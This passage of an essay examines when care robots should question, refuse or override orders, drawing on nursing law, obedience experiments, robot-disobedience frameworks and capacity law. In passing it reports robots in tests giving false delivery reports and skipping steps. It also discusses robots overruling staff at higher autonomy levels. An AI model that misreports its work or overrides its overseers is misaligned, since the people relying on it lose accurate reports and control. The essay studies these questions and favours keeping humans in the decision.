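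In the best-known Texas case, a nurse did not question a doctor's instruction and the patient died. In March 1980, Donald Floyd arrived at a small hospital in Raymondville with chest pain and numbness down his left arm. A doctor told the nurse on duty, Martha Lunsford, to send him to another hospital 24 miles away, and said that another patient was using the only cardiac equipment. Lunsford suspected a heart problem but did not take Floyd's vital signs. She asked his companion whether she knew CPR and told her to drive fast with the emergency flashers on. Floyd died less than five miles into the drive.

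The state nursing board suspended Lunsford's licence for a year but let her keep working under supervision. She argued that the doctor's order and the hospital's policy had left her no choice. In *Lunsford v. Board of Nurse Examiners* (1983), the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas disagreed, holding that her duty to Floyd came from her state licence, so neither a doctor nor a hospital could release her from it. The Texas Board of Nursing still relies on the case. A summary the board reviewed in January 2026 puts a nurse's duty to the patient above any doctor's order or facility policy, although these statements are guidance without the force of law.

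The court faulted Lunsford for not assessing Floyd, not telling the doctor how ill he was and not trying to stabilise him, which is a more modest standard than requiring her to disobey the order. The doctor testified that he knew only that Floyd had chest pain, and that an ECG machine and medicines were available. He might well have changed the order if she had gone back to him with Floyd's pulse and blood pressure. The same problem arises in a much milder form with Mrs Novak's gliclazide, because somebody in the room knows something that her doctor did not.

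Hospitals usually have a chain of command for when a doctor hears the facts and repeats the order. The LSU Law Center describes a typical one, in which the nurse takes the concern to the nursing supervisor. The supervisor may tell the nurse to carry out the order. If the supervisor also has doubts, they ask another professional, often the pharmacist when the question concerns a drug. Nobody should criticise the nurse for asking, since that would discourage future reports.

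A nurse who keeps reporting a problem to the same doctor may not have done enough. In *The Scope of a Nurse's Duty of Care in Utah*, Worel, Wirtes and Young give the example of an elderly woman on a blood thinner who has hit her head. Over five hours, a nurse phones the attending doctor four times to say that she is getting worse. Each time he orders medicines by phone but doesn't come in, and she dies of bleeding around the brain. In their view, the nurse failed the patient by not taking the case to someone above the doctor. They were writing for lawyers who sue hospitals, so they had reason to describe the duty broadly, but the court decisions they collect support their view. In a 1977 West Virginia case, nurses had called the treating doctor about a deteriorating patient, and he had sometimes come. The court still faulted them for not calling the head of department, which their manual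 required them to do.

Nurses need stronger grounds to refuse an order than to question one. In Texas and Washington, nurses must ask about any order they have reason to doubt. Worel and colleagues report that a North Carolina court in 1980 limited the duty not to obey a doctor to instructions that were "obviously negligent or dangerous". The comparison is rough, because a licensing board and a court hearing a claim for damages are answering different questions. But the difference makes sense, since refusing an order unnecessarily can deprive the patient of a treatment, which is worse than taking a few minutes of a doctor's time with a needless question.

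Texas also lets nurses at many workplaces invoke "safe harbor" if they believe an assignment would violate their duty to a patient. A committee of other nurses then reviews the situation, and the state board cannot act against the nurse's licence over it. The nurse must tell the supervisor when asked to take the assignment, not afterwards.

Nurses may act against an order without asking anyone only in emergencies. *Physician-Nurse Relationship*, a policy that the Washington State Medical Association adopted in 1987 and reaffirmed in 2023, accepts that, to keep a patient safe, a nurse may be justified in acting against a doctor's standing orders if the situation calls for prompt action and the doctor is not immediately available. The association adds that doctors should not treat this as a breakdown in the relationship. The policy is not law, but it is striking that a doctors' organisation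 wrote it. On Mrs Novak's evening, it would cover a nurse who found her sweating and confused and gave her sugar despite the rule against sweets, but not one who gave her sweets because he thought the rule too strict.

The 2018 edition of the UK nursing regulator's Code, published by the Nursing and Midwifery Council, allows nurses to delegate only tasks within the other person's competence. They must also supervise that person and confirm that the result meets the required standard. Unlike the American rules, the Code does not ban delegating nursing judgment as a category. A test based on competence would allow a robot more responsibility as evidence of its reliability accumulated, whereas the American ban would apply however well the robot performed.

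### What nurses did when a stranger ordered an overdose

Nurses do not always use the discretion they have. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment in which a stranger calling himself Dr Smith phoned 22 hospital nurses. He asked each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, twice the daily maximum on its label, and promised to sign the paperwork when he arrived. The drug was fictitious and the capsules were harmless.

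The nurses had several reasons to refuse. The dose was double the limit, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and hospital rules barred them from taking such an order by phone from a doctor they didn't know. Yet 21 of the 22 set off to give the drug, and a hidden observer stopped them before they reached the patient. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, 11 of the 21 said afterwards that they had noticed the dose limit, and the other 10 had not.

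Hofling also described the situation to 12 nurses and 21 nursing students and asked what they would do, and 31 of the 33 said they would refuse. The gap between these answers and what nurses actually did matters to anyone buying a care robot, because a manufacturer's assurance that its robot will question an unsafe order, or a language model's own answer that it would, is the same kind of evidence as the questionnaire.

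Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with very different results. They telephoned 18 nurses, used a real doctor's name and asked for an overdose of a drug the nurses knew. The nurses could also talk to their colleagues. Only two prepared the medicine. *Power*, an article in the Amsterdam psychology magazine *Spiegeloog*, notes that the other 16 all tried to check whether the order was correct.

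Obedience fell from 95% to 11%, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show why. The nurses in the later study knew the drug and had someone to ask, and nurses' attitudes to doctors may have changed in the eleven years between the studies. Both groups were small. The 1977 conditions seem closer to an ordinary ward, where most drugs are familiar and colleagues are nearby, so Hofling's figure probably overstates how often nurses would obey. Neither study supports the idea that a written rule against bad orders is enough to stop people from following them.

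Some of what helped the later nurses is easy to give a robot. It can look up the maximum dose of every drug it carries and message a second person. The wording of the message also matters. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021) had actors play senior doctors who persisted with a difficult attempt to insert a breathing tube. A student counted as speaking up only by challenging the doctor directly. Questions and suggestions did not count, because they are easier to make and to dismiss. If a robot asks the nurse to "confirm 20:00 medication", the nurse can easily tap the screen without thinking about the dose. It would do better to state that Mrs Novak has not eaten, that gliclazide could lower her blood sugar too far, and that it is holding the tablet until someone decides.

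### How far a robot resembles an aide

Read literally, the delegation guidelines do not allow a nurse to delegate a task to a robot, because they define the person who takes on a task as someone who is competent to perform it and verbally accepts responsibility for it. A robot can be programmed to say yes, but that would not commit anyone to the task. For now, a nurse who sends a robot to deliver a tablet is using equipment, and the nurse and the care home remain responsible for how they use it.

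Lawmakers and nursing bodies seem to want to keep it that way. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that bars nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from using nursing titles such as registered nurse. The law stops companies from advertising an AI nurse, but it does not settle which tasks a machine may perform. The ANA's 2025 code of ethics holds nurses accountable for their own practice, and the American Academy of Nursing's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* calls for AI to "support, rather than supplant" nurses' clinical judgement. That leaves open whether a robot that withholds a tablet supports the nurse's judgement or pre-empts it.

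The aide is still the closest human comparison to a care robot. Neither has a nurse's licence, and both do limited tasks based on someone else's assessment. In Lunsford's case, the court traced a nurse's independence from doctors and hospitals to the licence, which a nurse earns through training and can lose through bad conduct. A robot, like an aide, has no such licence, so the case gives it no authority to put its own view above a doctor's.

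But the guidelines implicitly rely on an aide's ability to turn down a task that feels beyond them, including on a day when the patient seems different. Current robots are bad at assessing their own performance, as the false delivery reports in Kim and colleagues' tests showed. A care home can partly make up for this by testing the robot on each task and repeating the tests periodically, as the guidelines already require employers to do for aides. For a robot, the obvious time to repeat them is after every software update, because an update can change how it handles an order it got right the day before.

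Aides also notice things that nobody told them to look for. An aide bringing a blood pressure tablet may see that Mrs Novak is sweating, or hear her call her daughter by the wrong name. The guidelines expect aides to pass on any concern about a patient's condition, which makes it tolerable to forbid them to change anything themselves. A robot reports only what its designers equipped it to detect. If it works under the same ban but notices less, the rule protects the patient less than its wording suggests. The care home then has to give the robot safer tasks than it would give an aide, or specify many more conditions under which the robot should call someone.

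Accountability is harder to replace. An aide is fully responsible for a delegated task, and an employer can retrain the aide or take the task away. Violato and colleagues describe how people become more obedient when they can regard the authority as responsible for the outcome. Staff could fall into the same habit with a robot if they assume it has checked the order. The robot itself has nothing to lose if it makes mistakes, although a care home can withdraw it and its maker may owe compensation under product liability law.

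There is a respectable argument for giving robots more discretion than aides have. A robot could hold Mrs Novak's full list of medicines, the times of her last doses and a live glucose reading, which is more than most aides can keep in mind during an evening shift. It would not comply out of embarrassment when a caller sounded confident, as some of Hofling's nurses may have. Nursing also already extends people's roles once they have shown they can do the work. ANA's *Nursing* (2026) treats competence as something people can define and measure, and if a robot passes the same tests as a nurse for a particular decision, refusing to let it make that decision begins to look like prejudice.

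The argument is strongest for narrow decisions with measurable inputs, such as whether a reading is below 4 mmol/L, and much weaker for general judgement. A machine that feels no embarrassment can still be too obedient, as many of the models in Nakao and Takemoto's tests were. A nurse who misunderstands gliclazide endangers the patients on one ward, but a robot with the same misunderstanding may share its software with every other robot of its model. Passing a test on one decision also shows little about how a robot will handle others, because a nurse's training covers thousands of situations that no examiner thought to include.

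A robot can provide most of the benefits of a nurse's discretion without having that discretion. Asking a question requires no licence, so the robot can query orders as readily as a nurse would and still be barred from changing them, as an aide is. If experience shows that it should do more, doctors and nurses can add permissions one at a time, as hospitals do with standing orders. Mrs Novak's doctor could start by setting the glucose reading at which the robot may bring her the juice and naming the person it must call when it does.

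## Checking an instruction before carrying it out

A robot can question an order only if its software can detect that the order is doubtful. Roboticists have proposed several procedures for this, most of which amount to a list of checks the robot runs before acting. The evidence for them comes from demonstrations, simulations and worked examples, so they are more useful to a care home for deciding what to ask a manufacturer for than for predicting how well a robot will perform on a ward.

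### Five tests for an instruction

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, proposed that a robot should accept an instruction only if it passes five tests. Applied to Mrs Novak's gliclazide, they go like this:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do the task? It has delivered tablets before.
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do it? The tablet is in the tray and the wheels work.
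3. Priority and timing: can it do the task now? The gliclazide is next on its schedule.
4. Social role: does its role oblige it to do this for this person? The order comes from her doctor.
5. Permissibility: would it break any rule or norm? That depends on whether anyone has given the robot a rule about gliclazide and missed meals.

The order passes the first four tests easily, so her safety depends on the fifth.

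Few people object to a robot that declines because it doesn't know how to do something or is busy. The fourth test, whether the instruction fits the robot's role, is harder to apply. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues give the example of a care home resident who asks a robot to follow her because she needs help in her room. The robot goes, although it was supposed to stay available in the common area. They count this as a mistake about its role. But a resident who says she needs help may well need it, so a robot that stays where it is should at least tell someone.

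In Briggs and Scheutz's software, the last two tests form a single rule:

obl(robot, X) ∧ ¬per(robot, ¬X) ⇒ goal(robot, X)

The robot adopts X as a goal if it is obliged to do X and is not permitted to leave X undone. It is permitted to leave X undone if X is dangerous, meaning that X could harm anyone. Taken literally, this definition would rule out most medicines. Gliclazide, for example, can cause low blood sugar even after a full dinner. In practice, the robot recognises only the harms that someone has described to it.

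Their demonstration used one such harm, walking off an edge. A person told a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to walk forward. Its sonar detected no support ahead, so it refused and gave that as the reason. When the person repeated the command, it objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked forward when told again.

The promise worked because the safety rule allows exceptions, but the rule includes no test of whether a promise is true. Mrs Novak might sincerely promise to eat a sandwich later and then forget. For medicines, a robot should probably accept exceptions only from a nurse. Briggs and Scheutz present their work as a proof of concept, and they had to write the explanations for refusals by hand.

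The procedure also has trouble when two people disagree. The robot is obliged to do something if any one of its roles obliges it. If the care home tells it to obey both the doctor and Mrs Novak, the doctor's order obliges it to bring her tablet, and her refusal obliges it not to. Briggs and Scheutz reserve some goals for administrators, which could settle who may change the medicine schedule but not whether she can refuse the tablet.

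### Guessing what an instruction is for

An instruction can be harmless in itself and still be part of a harmful plan. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) gives the example of a robot guiding a blind person. The next turn is safe, but the route ends at a crossing the person can't manage. The robot would do better to suggest another route now, which requires information about where the person is going.

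Mirsky and Stone's *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (2021) sets out five steps for this kind of intelligent disobedience. Their model is the guide dog, which learns when to ignore "hop up", the command to get moving again. They don't count a smart wheelchair that stops before it hits a wall as intelligently disobedient, because it can do this without inferring the user's goal.

Paster and colleagues applied the five steps to the case of Mohammed, the resident who misses smoking and asks a robot to help him relax and fetch his bag.

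1. Global objectives are the robot's standing goals, here Mohammed's physical and mental health.
2. Local objectives are what he wants at the moment, which is to relax.
3. Plan recognition means working out how he intends to do it. The robot has three ways of relaxing in its memory: chewing gum, meditation and smoking. When he insists on the bag instead of the gum, it settles on smoking.
4. The consistency check compares this plan with the standing goals. Cigarettes could worsen his breathing, but a refusal could worsen his depression.
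5. Mediation is the robot's response, which can range from another way of reaching the same goal to outright refusal. Here it says that it can't bring the bag and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse. A visitor who made the same request would simply hear that smoking is not allowed.

The third step is the weak point. Ruling out gum points to cigarettes only if the robot's list is complete, and the list left out the phone that might be in the bag. Mohammed's insistence shows that he prefers the bag to the gum, which would be true whatever was inside. The later steps can't correct the mistake because they start from the assumption that he wants to smoke. If he wants his phone, the robot would still find a conflict between smoking and his health, and refuse to bring the bag.

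A language model could suggest many more things a person might keep in a bag, but a longer list would make it harder to single out cigarettes. Asking him what he needs from the bag would be simpler. Mirsky and Stone allow for such questions, and suggest judging a robot partly by how often it resolves a conflict without disobeying. But Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that a robot can influence the speaker and bystanders for the worse when it responds to an improper request by asking for clarification, so "What do you need from it?" seems safer than "Do you want your cigarettes?"

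Even if the bag does hold cigarettes, the robot could bring it and tell a care worker, who would have time to speak to him before he lit one. The analogy between guide dogs and care-home robots is weakest here, because a dog at a kerb has no later chance to prevent harm.

Paster and colleagues concede that their framework assumes Mohammed and the robot share the same goals. But he may prefer smoking to good health. In that case, the robot can interpret his instruction correctly and still have a conflicting goal, and the framework puts health first without justification. Paster and colleagues also admit that the framework gives no guidance for several users. If Mohammed's daughter packed the bag and his nurse has forbidden cigarettes, the five steps don't specify whose objectives count as the global ones. They planned to test the idea in a simulation and in a video game, with one player as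 the resident and another as the robot.

Mrs Novak's request for sweets raises the same difficulty, since it could be a preference or a symptom. A glucose reading would help the robot tell which, without guessing what she is thinking.

### Mirsky's levels of autonomy

Mirsky adapts the scale used for self-driving cars to describe what disobedience would mean for machines with different amounts of independence. The last column of the table shows how the scale applies to Mrs Novak's care home.

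| Level | What the machine does alone | What disobedience means | Possible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, no autonomy | Follows a fixed sequence | None, though a fault can look like it | The robot stops in the corridor because a motor has failed. |
| L1, support | Helps with something a person is doing | Interrupting, asking or suggesting without being told to | It asks the nurse whether the gliclazide should wait. |
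| L2, occasional autonomy | Handles well-defined parts of a task | Ignoring an instruction | It keeps the tablet after the nurse has told it to deliver. |
| L3, limited autonomy | Works alone in some conditions and can hand over to a person | Taking control from a person for a time | It stops a lift that a care worker is steering, because Mrs Novak has stiffened. |
| L4, full autonomy under constraints | Works alone all the time, but people can override it | Breaking one of its constraints | It brings her juice although her care plan forbids it. |
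| L5, full autonomy | Works alone in all conditions | Rejecting its mission | It gives up delivering medicines. |

When a robot doubts an order, much of what a care home would want it to do requires only L1 independence. On this scale, asking the nurse about the gliclazide takes no more independence than a grammar checker needs to suggest a correction. Giving the juice ranks much higher, at L4, but it would not be disobedience under a standing order for low blood sugar.

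The levels are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Mirsky states that at L1 the user decides whether to accept a correction, yet one of the L1 examples is a grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. A guide dog appears at two levels, L2 when it refuses to cross a road and L3 when it pulls its handler around an obstacle. A buyer would learn more from a list of the orders a robot can refuse than from the label "L2 robot".

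One robot may also need different levels for different tasks. Mirsky observes that existing machines that take over from people mostly do so in navigation, where goals are clear, rules are well defined and sensors give quick feedback. Surgery and mental health care lack these advantages. A care robot could therefore have considerable freedom in steering around a wheelchair and very little in handling tablets. Mirsky also wants research to begin with clearly defined limits, human designers in ultimate control and fully cooperative settings, unlike a care home where residents push their tablets away.

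### Which commands to check, and in what order

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shorter sequence. The machine checks whether a command is feasible, then whether it is safe, then whether it fits legal, ethical and social norms, and finally whether it is an efficient use of the machine's time. A command to a cleaning robot might fail the last check because another robot is due to clean the same floor. The machine must give reasons for each refusal. In some cases a person may overrule the refusal, which starts a new round of checks.

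They fit Briggs and Scheutz's tests into this sequence. Knowledge and capacity belong to the objective and safety checks, role and permissibility to the norms, and priority to efficiency. This moves priority from third place to last, which affects what staff hear. When a busy robot receives a dangerous order and checks priority first, it will report only that it is busy. The nurse may then ask an aide to deliver the gliclazide instead.

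Putting feasibility first carries the same risk. If the robot's tray is jammed, it tells the nurse that it can't deliver the tablet, and she brings the tablet herself without knowing about the missed dinner. Briggs and Scheutz's program happens to avoid this because it checks for danger before it attempts the task and discovers the jam. For medicines, the safest course is to run every check, even after one has failed, and report all the problems together.

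Slavkovik and colleagues argue that questioning every command would be inefficient, and sketch three ways to choose which ones to examine.

A "deliberately non-compliant" machine refuses any request on a list that its designers fixed beforehand, such as requests for private information. The approach is simple and easy to justify, though its proponents admit it is not very robust. For example, a list that includes the diabetes drug gliclazide won't cover a new one that a patient's doctor prescribed last week.

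A "predictably non-compliant" machine starts its checks when something crosses a threshold, for example when a command interrupts another task or the battery is low. For Mrs Novak, a sensible trigger would be a diabetes tablet falling due when no meal has been recorded.

With "learnt non-compliance", the robot at first checks a random selection of commands to find which contexts, tasks and users tend to cause problems. This seems the worst choice for medicines. A dangerous command may be so rare that the robot never selects one to check. The robot could also learn to treat the people who make the most unusual requests as unreliable, and in a care home those might well be the residents with dementia.

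In the robot software described below, a full round of checks took less than a tenth of a second on average, which is fast enough to run for every command. A nurse's attention is more limited, so the selection should mainly govern which doubts the robot raises with a person.

### Rules with "unless" clauses

All these procedures need someone to specify what is permissible. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) developed a method for turning broad principles such as dignity into social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules. A SLEEC rule gives a default response and lists its exceptions, whereas Michael and Susan Anderson's medication robot weighs duties against each other. Lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users identify the principles, match them to what the robot can do, draft rules, check them for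 conflicts and revise them. Townsend and colleagues call the method a first attempt that sets aside many questions of feasibility, and they expect some moral disagreements to remain however long people discuss them.

In a much-used example, a robot told to open the curtains does so, unless the user is undressed, in which case it explains why it won't, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. People can follow this rule easily, but "unless" is hard to put in a form a computer can use. Logicians often treat it as "or", but *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that this fails when a rule has more than one exception, because two ways of writing the rule as a formula are then no longer equivalent. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) addresses such ambiguities by translating the rules into classical logic, which also lets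 a computer check them for consistency.

The choice of logic can determine whether the robot alerts a nurse. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine SLEEC rules for a robot serving people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. One applies almost exactly to Mrs Novak's request for sweets. If a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they can't eat now, unless their glucose is low, in which case it gives them an approved snack and informs the nurse.

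Another rule covers a patient who is not ready for a meal. The robot reminds them to eat, with three exceptions in this order: if they are asleep, it gently wakes them; if they are in dream sleep, it lets them sleep and informs the nurse; and if they are at risk of low blood sugar, it alerts the nurse. In the logic that De Sanctis and colleagues use, an exception applies only if all the earlier ones apply too, so a patient who is awake and at risk would get a reminder to eat and the nurse would get no alert. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the language in which the last exception that applies takes precedence, so the nurse would be alerted.

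De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, and the software produced the expected response every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. But they derived the expected responses from the same rules and logic that the software used. The perfect score shows that the software follows its rules, but it would still have scored perfectly if a rule had left out an alert that a patient needed. Four academics, all of whom had published on SLEEC methods, reviewed the rules. A diabetes nurse might have asked about the patient who is awake. The team also tried one rule on a real humanoid robot, but without the time limits, which that prototype could not yet handle.

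### Finding a conflict between two rules

Mrs Novak's care home might start with three rules.

- **Tablet rule:** When the gliclazide is due, bring it within 10 minutes, unless the log shows that she has not eaten dinner, in which case keep it in the tray and ask the nurse.
- **Juice rule:** When a glucose reading falls below 4 mmol/L, bring a glass of juice within 5 minutes and call the nurse, unless her care plan restricts drinks or she does not answer, in which case only call the nurse.
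- **Privacy rule:** When she asks the robot to leave, leave and stay out of her room for 60 minutes.

Each rule looks reasonable alone. A checker translates them into logic and searches for a sequence of events that leaves the robot no way to obey them all. It could find this one:

1. At 8:00 Mrs Novak asks the robot to leave, so it must stay out until 9:00.
2. At 8:20 her sensor reads 3.7 mmol/L. She can drink normally and answers the robot through the door, so it must bring juice by 8:25.
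3. It can't bring the juice without entering the room. Whatever it does, it breaks a rule.

The checker finds the conflict only if someone has specified that bringing juice means entering the room. Otherwise, it treats the two as unrelated actions. De Sanctis and colleagues likewise had to specify that their robot must never open and close a door at the same time.

The care home could resolve the conflict by adding "unless her glucose is below 4 mmol/L" to the privacy rule. It could also keep the robot out and have the nurse bring the juice, since Mrs Novak sent the robot away but may not mind a person. The privacy rule also conflicts with the tablet rule if she has eaten dinner and sends the robot away just before the gliclazide is due. In that case privacy should probably take priority, and the robot should tell the nurse that the tablet is waiting. The checker finds both conflicts in the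 same way, but it has no basis for deciding which rule should take priority.

Calinescu and colleagues found a similar conflict in the rules for a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One rule required it to call the emergency services after a smoke alarm. Another barred it from calling them for several minutes if the user had fallen and did not agree to the call. If both situations arose together, the robot could not obey both rules. To fix this, they suggested shortening the ban to one minute.

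A worse fault in the same rules was that the robot would never have called for help for someone lying unconscious on the floor, because that person couldn't agree to the call. To fix this, the robot had to be able to tell whether a person was responding, for instance by asking if they were all right. A robot following a rule that protects autonomy can easily treat silence as refusal, and Mrs Novak's robot could make the same mistake if her blood sugar dropped so low that she couldn't answer.

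*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks for five kinds of fault: rules that fail whenever they apply, rules that conflict only in some situations, redundant rules, rules so strict that they block something the robot ought to do, and gaps that allow something it ought not to do. To find a gap, someone must first name the bad outcome, such as Mrs Novak taking gliclazide on an empty stomach. In an early trial, eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist, wrote 233 rules, and the tool found 40 problems, about one for every six rules. The participants found the rule language slow and difficult to write, so the team added spelling and syntax help.

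Conflicts can also arise during a task. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) used the same tool to examine a system that tracks a patient's vital signs outdoors. If the patient withdrew some consent during tracking, the new consent settings ruled out the tracking, but stopping it would have defeated the monitoring goal, so the controller got stuck.

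### Fixed rules or a language model

A language model could instead read the care plan, the log and Mrs Novak's words, and decide each case. Fixed rules are clearly more predictable, because the same conditions always produce the same response and staff can learn what to expect. Language models are less dependable, as the skipped steps in Kim and colleagues' delivery tests showed.

A language model can handle more situations than a set of rules, because rules cover only what somebody foresaw. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules could describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and they have no settled test for when a set of rules is complete enough. If Mrs Novak says that her daughter brought cake at five, a language model can work out why that matters for the gliclazide, but the tablet rule checks only whether she has had dinner.

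Rules are usually easier to audit than a language model. After an incident, an investigator can see which rule applied, what the readings were and who approved the wording, and the care home can change that one line. De Sanctis and colleagues' system can load new rules while the robot is running. Rules become harder to audit as they multiply and interact, which is why the checkers exist. A language model can write a fluent explanation for any decision, but the explanation may not describe what produced the decision, and nobody can correct the model by editing a single line. Briggs and colleagues argued against leaving the wording of refusals to neural networks trained to produce whole replies, because such systems could not weigh what a phrasing implies.

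A care home can combine rules with a language model. De Sanctis and colleagues built their rules as a separate layer that can override the robot's plan, so a language model could do the planning. The rules limit what the model can do, but they don't make the whole robot predictable. Many of their conditions, such as "distressed" or "has eaten", require judgement. If a language model decides whether Mrs Novak is distressed, the rule is only as consistent as the model.

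The language model could still be useful for detecting problems the rules miss, provided it can only make the robot more cautious. It could make the robot hold the gliclazide and ask the nurse because Mrs Novak sounds confused, but it could not release a tablet that a rule had stopped. Even if the model rated the story about the cake as credible, the nurse would have to decide. The drawback is more questions, some unnecessary, for a nurse who may have thirty other residents to look after.

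## When a patient refuses care that has been ordered

Mrs Novak's doctor prescribed her blood pressure tablet for a good reason, and the robot brings it on time, but she pushes it away. Checking the instruction doesn't help much here, because she can still refuse the tablet even if the doctor was right to prescribe it.

### The right to refuse, and who has it

An adult with decision-making capacity may refuse treatment, including treatment that most people would accept. In American nursing homes that take Medicare or Medicaid money, federal rules give residents the right to request, refuse or discontinue treatment. In its guidance to inspectors, CMS expects staff to find out what a resident is refusing and why, explain what could happen, and offer alternatives.

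A doctor's order lets staff give Mrs Novak the tablet if she agrees, but it doesn't oblige her to take it. If she refuses, a robot that takes the tablet back and reports the refusal to the care worker has followed its instructions in full. This is the second grade of discretion, carry out and report. The robot would need more discretion to keep pressing her.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets out how to decide whether someone can make a particular decision. Staff must presume that an adult has capacity, so Mrs Novak doesn't have to prove hers. They must take all practicable steps to help her decide before they conclude that she can't, and an unwise choice is not enough to show incapacity. She lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain makes her unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. American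 clinicians commonly look for similar abilities: understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, reasoning about them and expressing a choice.

A nurse could assess Mrs Novak's capacity to refuse one tablet in a few minutes at the bedside. She would explain that the tablet lowers blood pressure and makes a stroke less likely, and ask Mrs Novak to say that back in her own words. Then she would ask why she doesn't want it. "They make me dizzy when I get up at night" is a good reason, whether or not the doctor would agree with it. If Mrs Novak says that her husband, who died years ago, has already given her the tablet, she may not understand her situation. Forgetting the conversation by breakfast would not count against her, because the Act requires her to retain the information only long enough to decide.

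The Act forbids anyone to infer incapacity merely from a person's age, appearance or behaviour, and a robot observes little else, even if it sees the patient every evening and can compare her speech tonight with her speech last week. A program that detects confused speech measures her general state, whereas capacity concerns one decision at one time. A robot may also miss that she misheard the question or is too tired to answer it, and the assessor is supposed to help with both problems. The Act protects a care worker who treats someone without consent only if the worker took reasonable steps to establish that the person lacked capacity and reasonably believed that they did. A worker who relied on a robot's score alone would struggle to show that.

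The robot's observations are still worth passing on. Capacity can come and go, and a log showing that Mrs Novak is usually clear at noon and muddled at eight would help a nurse choose when to ask. The log might also help staff notice cases they would otherwise miss, because people tend to question a patient's capacity only when she refuses care. If Mrs Novak had swallowed the tablet without knowing what it was, probably nobody would have questioned her capacity.

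If Mrs Novak does lack capacity, another person must decide for her, not the robot. In England and Wales, someone she appointed under a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare may be able to decide, or a deputy appointed by the Court of Protection. Otherwise, the professional responsible for the treatment must decide in her best interests, after considering her wishes and whether she is likely to regain capacity, and consulting people close to her. Her daughter doesn't automatically have the authority to decide. In the United States, Mrs Novak may have named a health care agent, and many states otherwise let close relatives decide.

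A proper decision that she should have the tablet doesn't by itself allow anyone to force her to take it. The Act allows restraint only when it is necessary to prevent harm to her and proportionate to that harm. Holding down an 82-year-old woman to give her one blood pressure tablet would be very hard to justify.

### The Andersons' reminder robot

Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, designed a medication robot for patients who ignore or refuse reminders. They called an early version EthEl and later used a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot weighs three duties: preventing harm from a missed dose, letting the patient benefit from the medicine, and respecting her autonomy.

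For each medicine, a clinician enters when it is due, the greatest harm missing it could cause, and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The clinician also enters the greatest benefit of taking it and how many hours it would take to lose that benefit. From these figures, the program calculates how much each hour of delay strengthens the case for acting. It first compares reminding the patient with leaving her alone. If she ignores the reminders, it compares notifying an overseer, such as a doctor, with staying silent.

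To balance the duties, the Andersons gave a machine-learning program example cases in which ethicists agreed on the right answer, and the program found a principle that fitted those cases. The principle is roughly that the robot should challenge a refusal when accepting it would mean allowing harm or giving up a large benefit.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, Mrs Novak's doctor rates the harm of missing the blood pressure tablet as 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, and expects it to take 24 hours to develop. After *t* hours, notifying the nurse scores +*t*/24 on preventing harm and staying silent scores −*t*/24, a gap of *t*/12. The robot notifies the nurse once the gap reaches 1 for harm or 3 for benefit, which happens after 12 hours, at eight in the morning. The thresholds are there to respect her autonomy, since without them the robot would report every refusal at once.

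| Medicine | Harm of missing it | Benefit lost | When the robot notifies someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller for a mild ache | 0 | 1, after 4 hours | Never, because the benefit gap cannot exceed 2 |
| Blood pressure tablet | 1, after 24 hours | 1, after 24 hours | After 12 hours |
| Medicine she cannot safely miss | 2, after 4 hours | 2, after 4 hours | After 1 hour |

AZoRobotics describes the robot's behaviour in the same way. The robot backs off if the patient refuses a painkiller, but if she can't manage without the medicine, it may insist or report her refusal to a human overseer.

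In Scientific American, the Andersons argue that a robot with ethical principles can handle situations nobody anticipated, and can cite those principles when asked to justify its behaviour. In the example above, though, the doctor's figures explain the robot's behaviour better than the principle does. If the doctor had rated the harm as 2 instead of 1, the robot would have called the nurse at two in the morning. A care home using such a system would need to record who entered each figure and on what evidence.

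More seriously, the clinician's figures leave out why the patient refused. The count of hours is the same whether Mrs Novak forgot the tablet, was confused or decided against it. In law, a capable adult's refusal remains just as valid as the hours pass. The calculation therefore seems reasonable for deciding when to tell a nurse, but poor for deciding how often to ask the patient again.

In later slides, published by Internet2 (2017), the Andersons rate six actions against a longer list of seven duties, which include keeping the robot ready for use and preventing the patient from staying immobile too long. In their example, a reminder is due. Reminding the patient loses no points for respecting her autonomy, warning her loses one and notifying an overseer loses two. The robot chooses to remind her. That is sensible for a first reminder, but a fifth should lose some points, and Mrs Novak might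 well prefer a quiet message to the nurse.

### How people judge a nurse who overrules a refusal

Much of the evidence on what people want from a robot in this situation comes from vignettes, short stories that participants read and then rate. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues began *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023) with a field study. An anthropologist interviewed 30 residents, with an average age of 80, in nine Finnish care homes and read them a story about a robot that forces medicine on an unwilling patient.

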